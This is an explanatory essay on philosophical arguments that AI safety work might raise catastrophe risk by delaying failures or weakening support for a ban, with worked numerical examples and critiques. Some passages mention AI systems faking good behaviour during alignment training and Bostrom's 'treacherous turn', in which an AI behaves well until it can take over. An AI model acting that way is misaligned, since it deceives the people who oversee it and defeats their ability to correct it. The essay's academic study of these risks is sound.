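# "AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?" and whether safety work raises catastrophe risk

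## What does "A Climb to Armageddon?" argue?

In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne argue that some of the research, engineering and policy work meant to keep AI from doing serious harm may backfire. A safety measure is anything people do to make an AI system less likely to fail at its current level of power. Such a measure can delay the first serious failure until the system is more powerful, so that the failure does more harm than an earlier one would have. They conclude that, under certain assumptions, it would be better not to take the measure.

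Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne posted the paper in May 2024 on arXiv, a public server for papers that have not yet gone through a journal. *Philosophical Studies* published it online in March 2025 and in its July 2025 issue (pages 1933 to 1950). The abstract of the journal version (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne 2025), which includes the three assumptions and the replies, is identical to the preprint's. The paper appeared in a special issue on AI safety, which the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had advertised in June 2023. The editors were the philosopher Cameron Kirk-Giannini and CAIS's director, Dan Hendrycks.

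Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne offer the argument as a puzzle. They write that much interesting philosophy centers on apparently sound reasoning that leads to a highly implausible conclusion, and they ask readers to treat the anti-safety argument as an example of this. Anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant has to decide which premise to give up. But they also take the argument seriously. They answer three families of reply (Optimism, Mitigation and Holism) and describe the argument's staying power as "surprising, challenging, and also somewhat disturbing".

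*A Climb to Armageddon?* assumes, without trying to prove, that AI threatens humanity. It cites a survey from Stanford's 2023 AI Index in which 36% of AI researchers agreed, at least weakly, that AI could cause a disaster on the scale of a full nuclear war within a century. Its argument doesn't need a theory of what an AI would want. The harm could come from misuse or from misalignment (an AI having goals its makers did not intend), and it could be deliberate or accidental. A separate paper, *AI Survival Stories*, which Cappelen and Hawthorne wrote with Simon Goldstein, examines four "survival stories", or ways humanity might survive AI. In the first two, something stops AI progress at a plateau.

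### The doomed rock climber

The expected utility of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The standard advice in decision theory is to take the action with the highest expected utility.

In the paper's example, you watch a rock climber start a climb that you are certain she cannot finish. At 4 feet above the ground, she asks you for chalk. The chalk is a safety device because it would improve her grip and make her less likely to slip at that height, but it will not get her to the top. If she falls now, she will break a few bones, but with the chalk she will fall from higher up and may die. Cappelen and colleagues think it would be irresponsible to give her the chalk, and it is hard to disagree about the case as they describe it.

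They then strip out the mountain. Take a kind of failure F, a quantity P that can rise or fall, and a safety measure S. A "Simple Anti-Safety Situation" is one in which you are sure of three things:

- an F will occur (Certain Failure);
- the higher P is at the first F, the worse things will be (Certain Increasing Badness);
- providing S will make P higher at the first F (Certain Assistance).

For the climber, F is a fall, P is her height and S is the chalk. For AI, F is a safety failure, P is the system's power and S is the safety measure under discussion. Given all three certainties, providing S is worse than withholding it in every possible future, so an expected utility calculation is hardly needed.

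The argument depends a good deal on what counts as a failure. A footnote in the preprint defines an AI failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. The first failure is the earliest such event, so an AI accident that kills 500 people would not count, even if nothing worse had happened before it. Cappelen and colleagues say that other definitions would also work, but they understandably call the choice "delicate". If the threshold were very low, a small accident would count as the first failure early on whatever anyone did, and a safety measure could do little to postpone it. If the threshold were as high as human extinction, it would be much harder to be sure that a failure would ever happen. Their matching definition for the climber, a fall to the ground that kills her, fits the story badly because the fall from 4 feet would not count as a failure.

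"AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?" concedes that the climber differs from AI in another way. Past a certain height any fall would kill her, so falling from higher up is no worse for her. The paper finds no clear ceiling on the harm from AI, because a system that could kill everyone might also be able to enslave or torture people without end. If there is a ceiling, according to the paper, the argument applies up to the point where a failure might be fatal.

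### The four premises

Few people are certain about all of this, and Cappelen and colleagues do not think they need to be. Suppose that spikes and pillows lie scattered at the foot of the cliff. A long fall onto a pillow might then do less damage than a short fall onto a spike. In the same way, a more powerful AI might help people to build better safety devices, and its failure might do less harm than the failure of a weaker system. The expected damage from the higher fall can still be greater. So they restate the argument in terms of expectations and call the result the non-deterministic version. It has four premises:

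1. Certain Failure: a safety failure will occur.
2. Getting Worse: the higher the expected power of AI at its first failure, the worse the expected state of the world.
3. Comparison: the expected power of AI at its first failure is higher with the safety measure than without it.
4. Common Decency: if you expect an action to leave things worse than they would be without it, you should not do it.

Let X be the power of AI at its first failure, s the choice to take the measure and n the choice not to. Comparison is the claim that the measure raises the expected power of AI at the first failure, so E[X | s] > E[X | n]. Getting Worse is the claim that the action with the higher expected X makes the expected state of the world worse, so taking the measure has lower expected utility, EU(s) < EU(n). Common Decency then rules the measure out.

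The argument now needs only one of its three original certainties, that a failure will occur. For the other two, it is enough to expect on balance that a failure at higher power does more harm and that the measure will push the first failure to a higher level of power. The certainty of failure is still necessary, although it appears in neither step of the derivation, because "power at the first failure" is defined only in futures that contain a failure. If the measure might prevent failure permanently, comparing expected power at the first failure would leave out the futures in which the measure did the most good.

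The Comparison premise turns a general worry about AI into an objection to safety work. Cappelen and colleagues support it by arguing that a measure that reduces the number of disasters lengthens the expected wait for the next one, and that AI keeps gaining power during the wait, which makes the next disaster worse. This argument relies on the empirical claim that AI will keep gaining power. If AI stopped advancing, delaying a disaster would not make it worse.

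This complaint differs from a more familiar one, which they cite from a textbook by Hendrycks. He says that safety and general capabilities are often hard to separate, so safety researchers should take care not to increase the risks from more powerful systems. Hendrycks is worried about research that itself makes AI more capable, but Comparison can hold even for a measure that adds nothing to an AI's abilities, as long as it prevents failures while other people make the system more powerful.

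Common Decency gets the least defence. Some moral philosophers would reject it as a universal rule, for instance because a person may have to keep a promise even when doing so makes things worse. Cappelen and colleagues grant that such views exist but think it "a bit desperate" to reject the argument on those grounds. That seems right, since hardly anyone defends AI safety work as a promise to keep whatever the consequences.

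### An invented example with numbers

The following figures are invented and count only deaths in the first failure. Suppose that AI can fail at one of two levels of power. A failure at level 1 kills 10,000 people and a failure at level 2 kills 100,000. Without a safety measure, the first failure comes at level 1 with probability 0.8 and at level 2 with probability 0.2. The measure reverses these probabilities.

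| | First failure at level 1 | First failure at level 2 | Expected level | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the measure | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 28,000 |
| With the measure | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 82,000 |

Expected deaths are 28,000 without the measure (0.8 × 10,000 + 0.2 × 100,000) and 82,000 with it (0.2 × 10,000 + 0.8 × 100,000). The measure makes a failure at level 1 much less likely, as its designers wanted, but it adds 54,000 expected deaths.

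Each row of probabilities adds up to 1 because of the Certain Failure assumption. If the measure instead had some chance of preventing failure altogether, with the remaining probability split between the levels in the same proportions, that chance would have to be above about 66% for the measure to be the better choice.

Expected power and expected deaths have to rise together when there are only two levels, but with three, expected power can rise while expected deaths fall. Suppose a failure at level 3 kills 10 million people. Suppose also that without another measure, the first failure comes at level 1 with probability 0.9 and at level 3 with probability 0.1, while with the measure it always comes at level 2. The measure raises the expected level from 1.2 to 2 but cuts expected deaths from 1,009,000 to 100,000. The conclusion therefore fails even though a failure at a higher level always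 kills more people.

Cappelen and colleagues guard against such cases in a footnote. In its careful form, Getting Worse is the claim that ranking the available actions by expected power at the first failure gives the same order as ranking them by expected badness. This is stronger than the truism that a more powerful AI can do more damage. It might hold for one safety measure and not for another, so anyone who uses the argument has to check whether it holds for the choice at hand.

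### Where the argument applies

The argument does not cover all precautions. Cappelen and colleagues exempt sterile surgical instruments, aircraft maintenance checklists, locks on front doors and name labels on hospital medicines. Getting Worse and Comparison do not easily carry over to these cases. Sterilising a scalpel does not obviously enable scalpels to become more dangerous over the years, and locking a door does not help anyone develop more powerful methods of burglary.

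Aircraft are a less clear-cut case than the other examples. Checklists may have helped to make larger aeroplanes possible, and larger aeroplanes kill more people when they crash. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the benefits of mass air travel clearly outweigh the occasional crash, and that anyone who denies this in effect accepts that their argument applies to aviation too. They would also be more worried if aviation were moving towards vehicles that carried millions of people at once. The exemption for aircraft therefore rests partly on the benefits of flying, and a defender of AI could try to argue similarly from the benefits of AI.

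"A Climb to Armageddon?" leaves open whether its argument applies to nuclear safety. It seems not to, because a reactor or a warhead does not grow more powerful the longer it goes without an accident. But one nuclear accident might trigger others, and the paper accepts that such knock-on effects would change the calculation.

*A Climb to Armageddon?* also distinguishes its argument from two better-known warnings. One is Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely, unless the world acquires much stronger preventive policing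 and global governance. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, which is more than a billion people, whereas the threshold for an AI failure in *A Climb to Armageddon?* is 10,000 deaths.

In Bostrom's picture, precautions such as better policing make devastation less likely, as one would expect. He notes that the hypothesis does not imply that civilisation is doomed, whereas Cappelen and colleagues assume a failure will happen and ask only when. They object that Bostrom does not explore how safety and power interact.

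The other warning comes from a 2023 *Time* magazine essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, titled *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. As Business Insider reported, Yudkowsky expected that building a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth. Cappelen and colleagues interpret this as a view that the dangerous AI emerges suddenly, while they see a continuing process in which the risk rises. The difference affects Getting Worse because, if the first failure kills everyone whenever it happens, postponing it cannot raise the death toll and extra time only helps. Their argument depends on failures varying in size, so that a safety measure can turn a smaller first failure into a larger one.

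Yudkowsky's remedy was an indefinite, worldwide ban. On the paper's page on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers debate, a reader objected that the climber case fits such proposals very poorly, and that pausing or halting AI is the central safety measure people are arguing for. The objection is fair as a point about scope. A halt that holds brings the climber down from the rock, and Comparison is false of it because AI does not gain power while the halt lasts. But Cappelen and colleagues do not oppose halts. They list a ban on certain kinds of AI research, restrictions on hardware and a shift away from certain kinds of safety work as policies their argument might support.

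## Can any premise of the argument be rejected?

Cappelen and colleagues sort the replies to their argument by the premise each one denies. Optimists deny Certain Failure because they expect safety to improve faster than danger grows. Mitigators accept that a failure will come but deny Getting Worse because they think people can limit the damage. The paper classes holists as denying Comparison, since they think the first failure is the wrong thing to look at. A person can combine these views.

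Few philosophers or safety researchers have replied to the argument directly. In January 2026, the University of Hong Kong's record of the article by Cappelen and colleagues showed no citations in the Scopus database. The nearest published debates concern other claims. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answered critics of *AI Survival Stories*, one of whom defended the prospect of aligning very powerful AI with human values. Kirk-Giannini, who co-edited the special issue, replied to Yum's worry that reducing the risk of misalignment may conflict with reducing the risk of misuse. That worry is about how people might use a well-behaved AI, and it doesn't depend on when the AI first fails.

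### Optimism

An Optimist can't reject the argument just by pointing out that safety measures reduce the number of disasters, because according to the argument, a longer wait before a disaster makes it worse. Cappelen and colleagues take seriously a different reply, "Optimistic Optimism", which is that safety can improve faster than danger increases. They argue that if there is no limit to the harm AI could do, this would require safety to come arbitrarily close to perfection.

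Optimists can take some encouragement from economic theory. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes models by Jones and Aschenbrenner in which a society that grows richer "pivots to safety", accepting slower growth for a better chance of survival. But heavy spending on safety may not make a society much safer, and Cappelen and colleagues name three obstacles that money may not remove.

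"AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?" calls one problem Bottlenecking. Every safety mechanism depends at some point on fallible people and devices, such as the programmers who write the safety code, the regulators who set the rules, and the switch that cuts the power. Each of these can realistically be made only so reliable.

Engineers usually respond by stacking several imperfect protections, so that a disaster happens only if all of them fail. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, accept that no technique can be arbitrarily reliable and examine how far stacking helps. Ten independent protections that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in 10 billion cases. If they always fail under the same conditions, the chance is 10%, the same as with one protection.

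Dung and Mai checked seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. They found that three techniques that fit easily into current practice are vulnerable to the same five conditions, including sudden jumps in capability and an AI that learns early to fake good behaviour. The three techniques are training on human ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model.

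Other combinations looked better, such as debate paired with representation engineering. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering adjusts a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. The two techniques mostly fail in different ways, although both could fail if a model drew dangerous lessons from its alignment training, and it is still unclear whether debate works in practice. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and they leave out monitoring and governance, which could add further layers of protection. Still, their findings support the pessimists' view of the techniques that companies find cheapest to use.

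The Perfection Barrier concerns the precision that safety requires. Cappelen and colleagues compare safety to darts, where a bullseye that fills 10% of the board can be more than ten times as hard to hit as the board itself, and the inner tenth of the bullseye can be more than ten times as hard to hit as the whole bullseye. Harm doesn't require this precision, because a powerful system can do a lot of damage at random.

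*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives this idea some mathematical support. It sets out conditions under which almost any goal defined by outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe, and specifying a safe goal would take a prohibitive amount of information. But it also gives conditions under which limiting the agent's capabilities averts catastrophe and still allows useful results. Its results also don't settle the case of systems that companies train and then deploy with frozen parameters, since those systems don't explicitly optimise such a goal while in use.

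An Optimist might hope to use AI's growing abilities to improve safety too, as Google DeepMind plans to do. Its paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes using AI to speed up safety research so that it keeps pace with capabilities, and having aligned systems help design and align their successors. Google DeepMind expects AI progress to accelerate safety and capabilities research at roughly similar rates.

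The reply to this plan is Equilibrium Fluctuation. Even if the powers to protect and to harm are evenly matched on average, their relative strength will vary, and one brief lapse in protection can cause a disaster. Cappelen and colleagues imagine Superman and Lex Luthor both growing stronger. Superman may usually be ahead, but the later Luthor first gets the upper hand, the worse the result.

This argument is strong if safety and danger are evenly matched, but much weaker if safety has an advantage, because randomness alone doesn't then make a lapse certain. Suppose safety's lead over danger is a score that moves up or down by one point each month. If both moves are equally likely, the lead is certain to run out eventually, however large it starts. If the chance of an upward move is 60%, a lead of five points has only about a 13% chance of ever running out. Larger swings would raise that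 figure, and Cappelen and colleagues expect them to grow as AI becomes more powerful.

#### Is failure certain?

A commenter on the LessWrong post by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne asked about the claim that failure is inevitable, "Isn't this just assuming the conclusion?" Strictly speaking, it isn't, because Certain Failure implies that safety measures do harm only if Getting Worse and Comparison are also true. But the premise does rule out the main benefit people hope to get from safety work, so it needs a strong defence.

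The three obstacles support Certain Failure only if the risk does not fall too quickly over time. A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a failure happens, given that none has happened yet. If H is the total hazard added up over a period, the chance of getting through that period without a failure is e<sup>−H</sup>. Suppose that fallible people and devices keep the hazard at 1% a year forever. The chance of avoiding failure is then about 37% over a century and less than 1% over 500 years. If the hazard instead starts at 10% a year and halves every year, H never exceeds 0.2, and the chance of never having a failure is about 82%. Imperfect safety therefore makes failure certain only if the yearly risk stays high enough, for long enough, that H grows without limit.

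Nobody has measured how quickly safety research can lower the hazard, as Gan points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). Gan, an economist, models a laboratory that divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. What the laboratory learns about safety lowers the hazard of every later AI model. A skill that the climber keeps as she goes higher is a better analogy for this knowledge than chalk.

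In Gan's scenario, development at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. If the laboratory instead does only safety research for a year, then resumes development and puts all its spare computing power into safety, the risk is 8%, even if safety research is only 69% as productive as the scenario assumes. But the inputs are judgments by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, not estimates from data. If productivity is below 57% of the assumed level, keeping the monthly risk under the scenario's ceiling requires delaying development by more than a year.

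The model also includes no risk after AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. One reason the danger might end there is that an AI still under control could help align its successors. But anyone persuaded by Bottlenecking would expect some risk to continue.

#### How large a chance of success is enough?

An Optimist only has to believe that a safety measure has a high enough chance of preventing failure permanently. Let D<sub>n</sub> be the expected deaths without the measure and D<sub>s</sub> the expected deaths with it if a failure still happens. If the measure has a chance q of preventing failure permanently, expected deaths are the same with and without it when (1 − q)D<sub>s</sub> = D<sub>n</sub>, or q = 1 − D<sub>n</sub>/D<sub>s</sub>. The table applies this formula to the invented example with two levels of power and to two variations on it.

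| Case | Expected deaths without the measure | Expected deaths with it, if failure still happens | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example: level 2 kills 100,000; its probability rises from 20% to 80% | 28,000 | 82,000 | 66% |
| Level 2 kills only 15,000 | 11,000 | 14,000 | 21% |
| Weaker measure: probability of a level 2 failure rises from 20% to 21% | 28,000 | 28,900 | 3% |

The weaker measure probably better represents what one researcher or project can do. It postpones failure only slightly, so even a small chance of lasting success justifies it. In the original example, the chance of lasting success needed to break even stays below 75% however deadly a level 2 failure becomes, because the measure makes such a failure only four times as likely.

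Cappelen and colleagues consider a gambler's version of Optimism, on which a tiny chance of reaching an AI utopia is worth the risk. They reply that utopia becomes harder to reach as the hazards around it get worse. The formula supports a narrower reply, that a tiny chance can justify a measure that barely postpones failure but not one that postpones it a long way.

Even if a failure is certain, it need not cause extinction. The premise concerns an event that kills at least 10,000 people, and humanity could survive several of those. Suppose a measure could not prevent such an event but cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%. With a world population of 8 billion, that would save 400 million lives in expectation, thousands of times more than the 54,000 expected deaths that the measure adds in the original example. Bottlenecks and lapses are good reasons to expect some serious failure, but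 they are weaker evidence that any particular failure will kill everyone.

### Mitigation

Cappelen and colleagues accept ordinary mitigation. For example, they think that if an AI is going to infect Alice with a potentially lethal virus tomorrow, people should develop an antiviral today. They object to such work only when it encourages faster development of more powerful AI.

"AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?" predicts that mitigating a final catastrophe would run into the same obstacles as preventing one. Rescue plans also depend on fallible people. Repair takes even more precision than prevention, much as cancelling the ripples in a pond is far harder than throwing in the rock, and deaths can't be reversed. A brief lapse in mitigation also does more harm when the system is more powerful.

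Even if all of this is true, Getting Worse could still be false. A Mitigator only has to reduce the damage enough that a later failure is no worse, in expectation, than an earlier one, even if both still cause harm.

Cappelen and colleagues also argue that mitigation can make things worse by changing when failures happen. If it delays them, they happen when AI is more powerful. If it keeps the average date the same but spreads out the possible dates, the extra damage from later failures can exceed the damage avoided by earlier ones. Suppose a failure at time *t* does *t*² units of damage. A failure at time 5 does 25 units. If the failure is equally likely to come at time 2 or time 8, the average time is still 5, but the average damage is (4 + 64)/2 = 34.

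The arithmetic is right, but it leaves out the purpose of mitigation, which is to reduce the damage from failures. A programme that spread failures out in this way and also cut the damage from each by more than about 26% would still reduce the expected harm. The result also depends on damage rising ever more steeply. If damage were capped at 30 because there was nothing left to destroy, the spread-out failures would cause average damage of 17, less than the 25 from a failure at time 5. Cappelen and colleagues also offer no evidence that real mitigation work spreads failures out.

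Cappelen and colleagues' own example of handles shows how much a Mitigator can establish. If someone fixes easily gripped handles to the rock, the climber is less likely to slip, so she will probably be higher when she does, but she can grab a handle on the way down. They accept that climbing with handles "could be a great idea", because the fall may do less harm even though it starts from higher up.

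The same thing can happen in the invented example. A measure that raises the probability of a level 2 failure from 20% to 80%, but reduces the deaths in such a failure from 100,000 to 15,000, cuts expected deaths from 28,000 to 14,000, even though it has no chance of preventing failure. Comparison is true of this measure, but Getting Worse is false. Because of this concession, defenders of the anti-safety argument can't condemn a measure just for letting AI become more powerful before it fails. They also have to show that the measure does too little to make the failure less deadly.

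### Holism

Cappelen and colleagues describe three kinds of Holist. Learning-from-failure Holists think a more serious first failure may teach people more. For example, a climber who breaks an ankle has to rethink her methods, but after a minor fall she may carry on as before. Net-positive-impact Holists think AI's benefits, such as medical discoveries, may outweigh even a terrible failure. Point-of-no-return Holists think that if the worst is coming anyway, people should at least prevent the smaller disasters that would come first.

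An example illustrates the point-of-no-return view. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. If you do, the first attack will kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but the total death toll will fall from 432,000 to 430,000. Nobody would let the village be destroyed to make the first attack less deadly.

The paper seems mistaken in saying that Holists challenge Comparison. Comparison is only the claim that AI will be more powerful at its first failure if people take the safety measure. By the paper's own description, Holists agree that the measure makes the first failure worse. They deny Getting Worse, the claim that a worse first failure makes for a worse world. The terrorist case fits this reading, because saving the village does make the first attack larger. But ranking the actions by the first attack doesn't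 give the same order as ranking them by the overall outcome, and the careful version of Getting Worse requires the two rankings to match.

"AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?" replies to Holists who appeal to learning from failure that its argument applies to every climb. If chalk makes one climb worse, it makes each later climb worse, and the losses add up. This reply works only if the climbs are independent, which these Holists deny. Suppose a second AI failure will kill a million people unless people learn enough from the first to prevent it. Without a safety measure, the first failure kills 10,000 and gives a 10% chance of learning enough, so expected deaths over both failures are 910,000. With the measure, the first failure kills 100,000 and gives a 50% chance, so expected deaths fall to 600,000, a benefit we would miss by looking at each failure separately.

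This kind of Holism is also weak because it depends on the larger failure teaching people more than the smaller one. With the invented numbers, if the smaller failure taught people just as much, expected deaths without the measure would be 510,000, and the measure would again do harm. Learning also requires survivors and enough time to apply the lesson, and Cappelen and colleagues reasonably doubt that institutions could keep up with rapid progress in AI. But in a footnote they consider the possibility that only the larger failure would frighten people into giving up climbing forever. They call this hope somewhat naive but admit that they have no knock-down argument against it. Their companion paper on survival stories discusses when accidents lead to bans.

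"AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?" replies to net-positive-impact Holists that the benefits are speculative, and that an AI that could cure cancer could also create a horrific virus. This is a fair answer to someone who would accept extinction in exchange for a few good decades, but it is less convincing for smaller failures. In the original example, the safety measure raises expected deaths by 54,000. If the extra years of safe operation led to treatments that saved more people than that, the measure would be worth taking.

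The paper's reply to point-of-no-return Holists is the best of its three. The terrorist case assumes that the later attacks will happen whether or not the village is destroyed. If the village's destruction led the town to improve its security, a 6.7% chance of saving the town would be enough to offset the 2,000 deaths in the village. The paper adds that nobody can be sure AI will cause the final catastrophe, since a superintelligent system might ignore humans much as humans ignore ants. A good safety record might also attract investment and bring the catastrophe forward. The paper acknowledges that these points make the outcome uncertain. They therefore weaken the case for safety measures without showing that the measures do harm.

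### Pausing

With Holism reclassified, none of the three replies denies Comparison. Only the LessWrong objection about pausing does.

A pause can even reverse Comparison. Gan separates the danger of using a model from the danger of moving to a stronger one. A pause removes the second danger while it lasts, but existing models can still fail, so more of the risk falls at the current level of power. If a pause raised the probability that the first failure came at level 1 from 80% to 90%, expected deaths in the original example would drop from 28,000 to 19,000, which, on the premises of Cappelen and colleagues, is a reason to pause.

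This fits the bans and hardware limits that "AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?" lists as possible policies. But the pause objection does not weaken the paper's case against technical safety work done while AI keeps gaining power.

One commenter on the post by Cappelen and colleagues accepted that the criticism applied to their own alignment methods, and had worried about this privately. But they added that developers seem to be rushing ahead even without promising methods. If so, withholding safety work would bring the first failure sooner but might not stop developers from building more capable AI afterwards, and the deaths in later failures would count as well.

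Temporary pauses are harder to assess than permanent halts. If researchers spend the pause on measures that prevent only small failures, Comparison may become true again when development resumes. If they learn things that also protect later models, the pause may lower the total risk. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses a similar model, in which the balance between opposing effects on risk also depends on the hazards and on how productive safety research is, not on anyone's preferences.

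The supply of computer chips matters too. In Gan's scenario, computing power quadruples in a year. A laboratory that waited a year could then repeat its original development path, at the original speed, with one eighth of its computing power instead of half. A pause that let chips accumulate would therefore make rapid AI development easier afterwards, unless the rules also limited their supply or use.

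## Could preventing small accidents make a halt to AI development less likely?

An accident can also do some good if it persuades people to stop building dangerous AI. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that preventing accidents has a hidden drawback, because it may lower the chance of a ban.

They describe four ways humanity might survive, any one of which would be enough. Scientific barriers might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful (a technical plateau), or humanity might ban the research (a cultural plateau). If extremely powerful AI does arrive, its goals might give it no reason to destroy humanity (alignment), or people might reliably detect and disable any system that tries to (oversight). The second argument against safety work concerns the ban, which would have to hold for thousands of years.

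### The Crucial Scenario

Cappelen and colleagues see three obstacles to a ban on AI development. There is no worldwide agreement that AI threatens humanity, governments and companies want the benefits of more capable systems, and developers are in a race, so if one stops, its rivals will go on creating the risk. Public debate might overcome these obstacles, much as humanity came to end chattel slavery, or AI systems might persuade people to stop. A third possibility is a warning shot, an accident or near-accident that alerts people to a larger danger while there is time to act. It could convince people that the danger is real and give rival governments something obvious to agree on, such as a ban on the capability that caused the accident.

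Cappelen and colleagues illustrate the worry with their "Crucial Scenario". In 2030, developers build an AI system that could destroy a small city. A safety technology stops it, and because the city survives, nobody intervenes to halt AI development. AI companies go on to build a system that can bypass the 2030 technology. They release it in 2040, and it destroys humanity.

In the climber argument, safety measures do harm by delaying failure, whereas in the Crucial Scenario they do harm by weakening political will, since people who have seen no disaster don't demand a halt. The second argument rests only on the claims that an accident would make a ban more likely and that a ban would make survival more likely. Someone could accept both while expecting humanity to survive anyway, so the argument doesn't require the Certain Failure premise. The accident also doesn't have to kill 10,000 people.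 Holists who hope to learn from failure start from a similar idea but use it to defend safety measures.

### How large is the cost?

Cappelen and colleagues don't estimate how much preventing an accident could lower the chance of survival by making a ban less likely. They say it depends on how likely the accident is to produce a ban and how much a ban matters for survival. They weigh this against the harm that prevention avoids and the benefits people get from AI while there is no ban. They don't conclude that people should let any particular accident happen.

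Suppose, for illustration, that the city has 100,000 inhabitants and that a lasting ban would cut the risk of human extinction by 10 percentage points. With a world population of 8 billion, the ban would save 800 million lives in expectation. The expected lives saved would equal the lives lost if the city's destruction raised the chance of a ban by only 1 in 8,000.

But if engineers learned something from the safety technology that cut the risk of extinction by an equally small 1 in 80,000, that alone would cancel out the lost chance of a ban. So the city's inhabitants hardly affect the calculation. The result depends mainly on whether safety work helps alignment and oversight more than it reduces the chance of a ban. The Crucial Scenario assumes that it doesn't, by stipulating that the system of 2040 bypasses the technology of 2030.

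The paper's own method of estimating risk allows a less one-sided test. Cappelen and colleagues multiply together the chances that each of the four routes to survival fails, given that the earlier ones have failed, and apply this method to several imaginary forecasters. For three of these forecasters, the table assumes that safety work raises the chance that oversight succeeds by 10 percentage points but lowers the chance of a ban by 10 points.

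| Forecaster | Chance of a ban | Chance that oversight succeeds | Risk of destruction before the change | Risk after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 6.25% | 6.00% |
| Alignment fan | 20% | 40% | 21.60% | 20.25% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 30% | 10% | 47.88% | 48.64% |

The exchange is slightly good for the first two forecasters and slightly bad for the third, who trusts a ban much more than oversight. Nobody knows the real rate of exchange, but if the ban lost 20 points for every 10 that oversight gained, all three would be worse off.

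### Accident leveraging

Most safety research aims to prevent accidents. Cappelen and colleagues want people who take a ban seriously to consider accident leveraging as well. This means working to raise the chance that an accident or near-accident leads to a ban on research into potentially dangerous AI.

They name three features that make an accident more likely to have this effect. The first is size. A tiny accident is unlikely to stop AI research, while one that killed half of humanity surely would, but larger accidents are also less likely to happen. The accident must also be clearly caused by AI, since people will be tempted to blame human error. Finally, it must not have an easy fix, or developers will correct the fault and carry on.

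Cappelen and colleagues therefore suggest that supporters of accident leveraging may have reason to prefer liability to licensing, because liability is less likely to prevent accidents. Under a licensing system, a company needs approval before it releases a product, and the regulator checks the product for dangerous capabilities. Under a liability system, the company can release the product but has to answer for any damage. Cappelen and colleagues add that campaigners should hold the whole industry responsible, not just a few bad actors.

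The preference for liability over licensing seems weakly supported. The threat of large damages also gives companies a reason to prevent accidents, so a liability system that worked well would produce few warning shots. Lawsuits tend to put the blame on one company, which Cappelen and colleagues want campaigners to avoid. A licensing body would already have inspectors and the legal power to refuse approval, both of which a government would need to enforce a ban.

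### Airships, reactors and cars

The main historical evidence for warning shots comes from airships and nuclear power. Cappelen and colleagues say that the Hindenburg disaster, in which a German passenger airship burned in 1937, ended the development of airships. They also cite the effect of Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima on reactor construction. Nobody was injured at Three Mile Island in 1979, yet they note that no American nuclear plant has been built from scratch since.

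Their counterexamples are cars, which kill over a million people a year, and air pollution, which kills roughly 7 million. Yet cars have kept getting bigger, and governments have not systematically banned polluting devices.

Judging by these cases, the number of deaths matters less than one might expect. A burning airship or a reactor meltdown is a single dramatic event with an obvious cause, while deaths from cars and dirty air are scattered and familiar. How easily people can do without the technology also matters. Aeroplanes could replace airships, and power companies could burn coal instead, but few people could easily give up cars. An AI accident might be as dramatic as the Hindenburg, but AI is becoming as hard to give up as the car. Cappelen and colleagues warn of "points of no return", after which people depend on AI too heavily to resist its further development.

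The nuclear precedent is also weaker than it looks. American power companies were already cancelling reactors before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and two new reactors started up at an existing plant in Georgia in 2023 and 2024. France kept building reactors through the 1980s. The accident contributed to a long slowdown in one country, whereas a ban on dangerous AI would have to cover every country that could build it. Cappelen and colleagues accept that none of their precedents has shaped a technology for close to a thousand years.

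### Objections and a reply

In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents much more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be necessary. They also question whether the strategy would work. They expect companies that profit from AI to explain away a small accident as a fixable glitch, while a near-extinction event might come too late for anyone to control the technology. A useful warning would have to be too serious to explain away but early enough for people to act on it.

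The objection they consider most serious is that there may be no warning. An AI system might behave well until it was powerful enough to take over, which Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn". Any effort put into accident leveraging instead of prevention would then have been wasted. Some dangerous systems may still fail visibly first, so this doesn't refute the strategy, but it lowers the value of waiting for accidents.

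Sterri and Skjelbred propose using anger over automation instead. If AI quickly replaced large numbers of workers, labour movements might unite across borders to demand a ban, and companies would find mass unemployment hard to dismiss as a glitch. In the short run, this strategy might even mean opposing policies that slow automation or soften its effects. Sterri and Skjelbred admit that it is ethically dubious and could backfire, for example by bringing authoritarian governments to power or by leaving skilled people unemployed and willing to misuse AI.

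Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied in the same journal that they don't support causing or allowing accidents, and want only to put more resources into turning accidents that have happened into effective policy. Everyone allows accidents in a loose sense, they say, because nobody does everything possible to prevent them. But in the sense that matters morally, they argue, a person typically allows an accident when they know they could have prevented it and others would ordinarily expect them to help.

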